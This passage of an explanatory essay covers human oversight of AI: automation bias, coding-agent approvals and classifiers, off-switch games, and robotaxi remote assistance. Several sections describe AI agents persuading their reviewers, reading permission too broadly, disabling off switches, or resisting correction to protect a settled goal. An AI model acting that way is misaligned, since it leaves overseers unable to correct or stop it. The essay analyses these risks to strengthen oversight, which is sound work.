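| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the experts were wrong more than half the time. The researchers had made up the advice, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures may not apply in a hospital.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong was higher than 7 percent. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the errors larger.

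Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

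The interface can also encourage the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the expense reviewer can approve a claim with one click but must type a reason to reject it, the company is making approval the easier choice.

### When errors become rare

Better automation can make the whole system safer even if it makes the person worse at catching errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving five. A new model then makes only one error a month, but the reviewer has stopped expecting errors and catches 10 percent of them, leaving an average of 0.9 a month.

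| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Slightly better model | 6 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Much better model | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Much better model after a faulty update | 10 | 10% | 9.0 |

The reviewer used to prevent five errors a month and now prevents one every ten months. At two minutes per decision, she works 33 hours a month, so preventing one error now takes her about 333 hours instead of seven. Removing her would raise the remaining errors only from 0.9 to 1.0 a month. If catching errors is her whole job, the company could spend the money better elsewhere.

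The other rows show that a modest improvement in the model can make the system worse if the reviewer relaxes too much. If a faulty update brings back the old error rate, nine errors get through instead of five, because she doesn't become attentive again as soon as the errors return. The company might not know that she is no longer a safeguard and continue to count her as one.

The fall from 50 to 10 percent is a made-up example, but people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

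### What coding agents' users approve

Coding agents provide evidence from everyday work. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

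People could read every command and still have a high approval rate, since most of the commands are harmless. But when Claude presented a plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Some of those users must have changed their minds rather than found a fault in the plan. Even so, people seem to engage more with a few large decisions than with a stream of small ones, which supports giving them the decisions in the upper layer.

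Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step (in the loop) to stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). But people who complete 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

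To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that permits or blocks each action, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

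The counts also show that a tired person adds little as a second check. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped about 90 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for the classifier alone.

Anthropic makes the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own files might do better. The classifier also did worse on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic warned that it would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The evidence is still strong that routine human approval offers much less protection than it appears to.

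Anthropic responded by making the classifier the default for most individual and team users from 14 August. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI had added automated review to its coding agent, Codex, in April, as an option users can turn on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven it denied, so only three questions reached a person.

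Both companies keep a role for people in high-stakes cases. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review important changes to live systems, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that higher-risk actions should stop for review. A person who receives three questions instead of 720 has time to read them, but like Bainbridge's operator, she now waits for rare events.

### How far the machine should trust the answer

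The machine can also rely too much on the person. In one case, a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. How much an answer should change the machine's estimate depends on how often people give that answer when it is wrong.

Suppose an agent puts the chance that a command is dangerous at 10 percent and asks its user. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. If users approve 97 percent of safe ones, the chance of danger after an approval is

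(0.10 × 0.864) / (0.10 × 0.864 + 0.90 × 0.97) ≈ 9.0%

so the approval has told the agent almost nothing. A refusal is more informative and raises the chance of danger to about 33 percent. If the user caught 90 percent of dangerous commands, her approval would reduce the chance to about 1 percent. These figures combine two groups of people, so they are only a rough guide, but a system could estimate such rates for its own reviewers. It might then ask for a second opinion when a quick approval comes late in a long session.

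An approval also gives permission, and the machine can interpret that permission too broadly. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change didn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

Refusals need different treatment. If the finance director refuses a payment that the agent is 95 percent sure is correct, the agent should still hold the money, because she has the right to decide. It can show her a fact she missed, but if it keeps rephrasing the request until she gives in, her approval means very little.

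### When the machine argues its own case

An agent that explains its request is also arguing for it, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

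The AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

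The effect mostly faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The fading matters little for a reviewer, whose approval takes effect at once. However, the experiments concerned political opinions and donations, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. An expense agent has no such instruction, but if developers train it to finish tasks, it may learn that convincing requests get approved. Trębacz and colleagues mention pressure on the main agent to treat an approval as another obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with bad objectives could sway the people who audit it.

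Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In tests, adding the messages and the agent's tool results made the classifier perform worse. A human reviewer usually needs some explanation, but the software could show her the receipt and the rule before the agent's argument, and limit that argument to 50 words. The limit wouldn't make the agent harmless, since the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average.

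### Which remedies help

A randomised trial gives some support for showing users how uncertain a model's answers are. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each answer. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Three other models supplied the ratings, so they were closer to a second opinion than to a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Ratings based on a model's own confidence would show a green light when the model was confidently wrong.

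Explanations have produced mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists different kinds of advice from GPT-4, or none. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since the step-by-step answers were right 80 percent of the time and the diagnosis-only answers 75 percent.

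When the top answer in a ranked list of five possible diagnoses was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that answer in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for those who saw the reasoning. The list may have looked thorough without giving radiologists anything to check.

Showing people the model's reasoning doesn't always help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing it to physicians didn't reduce the effect of the model's biased answers, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that could reconcile these results, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The expense reviewer can quickly check a link to the rail company's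 strike notice, but not a statement that the claim is "consistent with normal business travel".

**Deciding first** means the person records an answer before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among methods that reduce over-reliance. But Chanda's physicians all answered first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the model. The person also has to do the whole task, which uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. A company could reserve this method for large payments and a random sample of the rest.

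**Planted test cases** make errors less rare for the reviewer. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into real X-rays for this reason. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep detecting rare targets afterwards, when several other methods had failed. In the example with one real error a month, 20 planted errors would take the reviewer 40 minutes. If they restored her catch rate to 50 percent, she would miss 0.5 real errors a month instead of 0.9. They would also let the company measure her catch rate, which it can't do from a single real error. The software must keep the planted cases from causing real payments. The cases should also resemble real errors, or she will learn to spot only the tests.

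**Rotation** returns people to manual work so that they keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The colonoscopy study is evidence of the loss of skill that rotation is meant to prevent, but it didn't test rotation.

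The expense company could have its reviewer decide 20 ordinary claims a week without seeing the agent's answers. This would take about 40 minutes, keep her familiar with normal hotel bills, and give the company independent decisions to compare with the agent's. It wouldn't prepare her for a failure such as the agent paying everyone twice, so she would also need a drill, as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator.

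## Who has control and who answers for the result

A drill can teach the expense reviewer to notice that the agent is paying everyone twice, but she can do something about it only if the company has given her the power to.

| Power | Example | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell the agent that a hotel bill looks inflated | The agent decides without her |
| Approve | Release a payment that is waiting for her | The payment keeps waiting |
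| Veto | Cross a payment off the noon list | The payment goes out at six |
| Redirect | Tell the agent to book a cheaper hotel | The agent keeps to its plan |
| Stop | Halt all payments | Payments continue |

In some robotaxi fleets, the car may reject a remote worker's suggestion, so the worker only advises. Approval and veto can look identical on a screen. The difference matters most when the reviewer is away, because an action that needs approval waits, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. Stopping the system requires the least knowledge but can leave work half done, for instance if the agent has cancelled an employee's flight and not yet booked another. Redirecting it requires the most, because the person has to see what is wrong with the current plan and supply a better one.

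### Having the right to refuse

Effective control is the ability to understand and change what a system does. A reviewer can lack this ability despite having every formal right to refuse.

Suppose an employee who can reject an AI system's plans receives a 60-page proposal to move the company's travel bookings to a new supplier, based on price forecasts she can't assess. She has the power to block it, but she is about as likely to reject a good plan as a bad one. Rejecting everything she doesn't understand would give her a crude kind of control, but few companies would tolerate that for long.

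Now suppose she understands the payments but has only two seconds before each one goes out. At 240 words a minute, she can read eight words in that time. She would regain control if the company held payments for an hour or let her set the rules in advance.

Finally, suppose she understands the plan, has all afternoon to review it and refuses it, but the software then passes it to a manager who always approves. Her refusal is recorded but doesn't stop the plan. A milder version of this can arise by accident. Suppose the software sends a refused payment to another reviewer, up to five in all, and each independently refuses a bad payment 80 percent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so about two-thirds of bad payments would be approved, compared with a fifth if the first refusal were final.

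People could also lose effective control without any change to the rules. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable agent would have a reason to cause this if it treated its goal as settled and saw no value in correction, because any chance of being overridden would make it less likely to achieve that goal. An agent whose goal was human welfare couldn't achieve it by destroying people, but it could persuade its overseers never to object or make itself too useful to switch off.

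Adding up everyone's welfare gives such an agent little reason not to harm its overseers, because there are so few of them. If 80 people in a population of 8 billion hold the override, losing all of their welfare lowers the total by only one part in 100 million. The argument is theoretical and assumes an agent that consistently maximises a single score. Clark accepts that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that an agent would have a reason to protect its overseers if it expected their correction to be useful.

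### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal may want someone to check its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

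Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she errs at rate *e*, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

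0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This stays above zero until *e* reaches 6/14, or about 43 percent. Beyond that point the robot does better to switch itself off. Even an extremely unreliable person is therefore worth asking here, mainly because the robot is so uncertain whether the action is good. The result is very different for a confident robot.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
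|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot, however confident it is, never does worse by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether to switch it off. Her decision only adds information, which can't hurt a robot that uses it sensibly. But if the robot is certain of the right choice, even the smallest chance of human error is enough to make it bypass her. They don't think this is always wrong, since a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

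A constant error rate is a simplification, since people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper uses a formula in which the chance of allowing an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where e is the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β set to 10, she wrongly stops 27 percent of the good actions in the example but allows only 12 percent of the bad ones, and waiting is worth about 3.4.

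Her answer has to depend on whether the action is good. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The expense agent would be in much the same position if its reviewer approved nearly everything.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making a robot extremely unsure of itself. The robot would accept correction readily but choose badly among the options it could propose, and the loss grows with the number of options.

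### Objections to the game

The robot in the game makes one decision, can ask the person without lowering the payoff, and has no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. In practice, asking also lowers the payoff. If the reduction is 3 in the example, waiting is worth 3 − 14*e*, and the break-even error rate falls from 43 to 21 percent.

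A more serious problem is that the robot may be wrong about what it is uncertain of. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so that it counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. When the person tells the faulty robot to shut down, it carries on because it expects a gain whatever she wants. A faulty robot and a harmful action coincide 5 percent of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody in the example can gain more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot.

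Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command makes it worth using again, with an average value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route where the command is unavailable, the faulty version takes it and the loss returns. Carey argues that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the robot's whole understanding of human values.

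*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

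| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant can have a good reason to bypass its user even when it shares her aims perfectly and she is perfectly rational.

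The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has, and Garber and colleagues show that full communication lets it defer every time. But giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the assistant defer less often. The researchers also note an earlier result that the game's main conclusions hold only if human feedback is free.

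Other versions of the off-switch game also support the role of uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine dealing with a person of limited rationality keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that the model covers any choice about whether to defer to a person. This makes it similar to the wholesaler's rule for invoices, except that the rule assumes the agent will comply, and the game is a way to work out whether it would want to.

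Uncertainty is therefore worth building into an agent, but Carey seems right to object that it is a poor substitute for a stop that works when the agent is mistaken. For the expense company, such a stop means a payment system that refuses transfers once someone has pressed stop, whatever the agent has concluded about her wishes.

### Schulman's leash

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk from December 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) started from the opposite assumption, that researchers have solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He argued that people could lose control even then. AI systems would outperform people at nearly every job and make decisions faster, so companies, and perhaps armies and governments, would have strong reasons to let AI run them.

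He proposed a "leash" that the AI system enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, it would have to get a person's approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the system might need to teach her the background and then quiz her.

This addresses the case of the reviewer with the 60-page plan, and it would also rule out two-second approvals. Its weakness is that the system that teaches her also chooses what to teach. If it leaves out the new supplier's poor safety record, she can pass the quiz and still approve a bad plan. Having someone else write at least some of the quiz questions would help.

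Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways" and gave two objections. One is that the leash slows work down, so companies will feel pressure to remove it. If a firm's agents make 200 consequential decisions a day and each takes 15 minutes to teach and test, the firm needs 50 hours of human attention a day, or about seven full-time people, while a competitor without the leash needs none.

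He thought the more serious objection was that once regulators are involved, people in every occupation will have a reason to lobby for rules that stop AI from doing their work. He said the New York subway, for example, still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Crootof and colleagues would call this the "warm body" role, and rules requiring human control could give it to almost anyone if they were broad enough.

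Coding agents have since used a weaker version, in which the agent asks before acting but nobody tests the user's understanding. Anthropic's decision to replace most of Claude Code's permission requests with a classifier fits Schulman's prediction about pressure to remove the leash, although the company also had evidence that the requests offered little protection. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the related problem of when to use limited human oversight. A leash would have the same problem, since the burden it imposes depends almost entirely on which actions the designer counts as "consequential".

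### Meaningful human control

One way to control an AI system is to involve a person in each important decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people can have meaningful control over a system without being present when it acts. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it had wide support but no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

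The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a city wants delivery robots to slow down near a school because children may run out. A robot that slows when it detects children meets the condition, but one that slows at three o'clock because its old traffic data shows congestion does not, even if the two behave identically on most days. They would behave differently if the school moved or changed its hours.

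The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's action leads back to at least one person who designed or uses the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. An engineer who knows that the robot's cameras miss small children in heavy rain, and accepts that she must deal with this, could meet the condition. A remote worker who presses "continue" without knowing about this flaw could not, although she was the last person to touch the controls.

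This account explains why adding an approval button may achieve nothing. It also explains how the reviewer with two seconds might be part of a well-controlled system, if the director who set the payment limits understood what the agent would do within them. The account is hard to apply when the city, the robot company and the customer waiting for groceries have different reasons, because tracking doesn't settle whose should take priority. It's also possible that no one meets the tracing condition, if a system contains a model whose behaviour no individual understands well enough.

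### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, investigators and journalists often trace the outcome to whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that an operator with little control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

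One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

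Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. The operators could override the safety system but lacked the information to do so well, much like the reviewer with the 60-page plan.

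Elish saw the same risk for the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The driver had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A person in a crumple zone may have done something wrong and still have to answer for other people's decisions as well as her own.

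### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers can create crumple zones by requiring a person without checking what that person can do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automation, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

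Green first argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion often makes results worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

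His second criticism is that the promise of oversight makes it easier for buyers to adopt a bad system and avoid blame for it. After a false facial recognition match led to a Black man's arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Courts have made similar mistakes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same sentence without the tool. Green argues that a tool has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

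He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Human review seems to help in some systems. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them. These differences between systems are a good reason to demand evidence about the one an agency wants to use. Green's proposal would also give the decision to people who can reject the whole system, a power that front-line reviewers almost never have.

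### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of the policies Green studied in describing what an overseer needs. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

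- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under the law.

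These requirements cover the understanding and formal powers a person needs for effective control. They don't specify how much time a person must have to decide or how many errors she must catch. The requirement about automation bias is especially weak, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite explicit instructions to check.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

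| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system launched in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

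The amendments also let the Commission limit these requirements for some products if other EU law gives equal protection. They move AI in machinery to separate rules that should provide a consistent level of safety. The ordinary expense agent probably isn't high-risk, so its company would have to decide for itself what its reviewer needs.

### Keeping someone responsible

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month. Its software gets 2 percent of them wrong, and officials who review every case raise the error rate to 3 percent through mistaken overrides. Their review adds 100 wrong decisions a month. If accuracy were all that mattered, the office should remove the officials from the process.

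But someone whose claim the office refuses can reasonably want more than a low error rate. She may want to know why, describe circumstances the form had no space for, and have the decision changed if it is wrong. Green cites the philosophical argument that justice in an individual case requires human judgment when the decision involves ethics and context, and evidence that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

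Holding a person responsible also gives them a reason to fix the system. If the software wrongly refuses the same kind of claim every month, a named official who has to explain this in public will probably push for a correction. The software can't be fired or made to pay compensation. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that the builders of AI systems are responsible for how those systems behave, and can't delegate that responsibility to models or share it with them.

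The responsible person doesn't have to decide every case. The office could let the software decide and have an official hear appeals. If half of the 200 people with wrong decisions appeal and the official corrects 80 percent of those, the office fixes 80 errors and avoids the extra mistakes from routine overrides. But the 100 people who didn't appeal still have wrong decisions. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that others suffer harm before it arrives. The office should therefore also check a random sample of refusals, and the official needs the power to suspend the software if the sample contains too many errors.

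In the expense company, the finance director is better placed than the reviewer to answer for the system as a whole, because the director sets the payment limits, the deadlines and the number of reviewers, and can take the agent out of use. The reviewer can fairly answer for approving a fake invoice that she had the time and information to recognise. If she approved it after two seconds because 300 others were waiting, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave her that queue.

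## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

Robotaxi companies also have staff who answer a queue of requests, and a backed-up queue or a wrong answer affects what happens on public streets. Regulators have investigated two such failures at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

Much of what is known about these staff comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, remote assistance, for Aurora's driverless trucks. A person gives the vehicle information or advice, and its software decides whether and how to act on it. In remote driving, by contrast, the person controls the vehicle's movement.

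### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that does all its own driving. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of remote staff, whom Waymo calls agents. An available agent with the right training answers, then returns to the pool. Nobody watches a particular car. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

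The car keeps making decisions while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent responds. The car can also reject an answer or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

A specialised team in the United States also handles collisions and talks to the police. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

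Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. An answer takes a matter of seconds on average, including the agent's time to review the request, so the extra 0.2 seconds per round trip makes little difference.

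These figures give a rough upper limit on how often agents can answer. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour on average. If each answer took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The actual rate is probably much lower, because agents need spare time and some are dealing with collisions.

### Staff who can drive the car

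Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise the car, change its path or move it a short distance, and as a last resort they can drive it. Tesla said in its letter that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

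Remote driving puts a person back inside the fast control loop. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If the signal's round trip takes 0.3 seconds and the driver takes one second to react, the car travels almost six metres before a correction takes effect. That distance grows with speed, so the speed limit is an essential part of the design.

Tesla's robotaxis have crashed while remote staff were driving them. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in Austin, Texas, in July 2025. A safety monitor in the car requested help, and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove over the curb into a metal fence. Another crash under remote control followed in Austin in January 2026. Electrek (2026) reported a third, in Houston, at 2 mph and with only property damage. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how often Tesla's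 staff drive remotely.

A remote adviser is less likely than a remote driver to send a car into a fence, because the car's software can reject the suggested route. But an adviser can't move a stuck car if its software rejects every suggestion. Each company has accepted one of these risks to reduce the other.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote staff member to confirm that the car can go.

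In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that cars making this request wait until an agent deals with it. This differs from the general account in the letter to Markey, because the agent was in the loop at these intersections.

This worked for about five hours. Some signals had failed by noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems until about 5 PM, when requests rose well above usual and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to its depot since about 3 PM because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 PM it suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars.

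Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Waymo attributes some of these stops to traffic jams, erratic drivers and ordinary delays such as a crowded merge, rather than to dark signals. Its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

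The 96 percent figure covers how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a lane for 50 minutes would count the same as one that blocked it for two minutes, if both eventually drove away.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave the city's account after a hearing in March. It reported that someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent in Waymo's filing. It also referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

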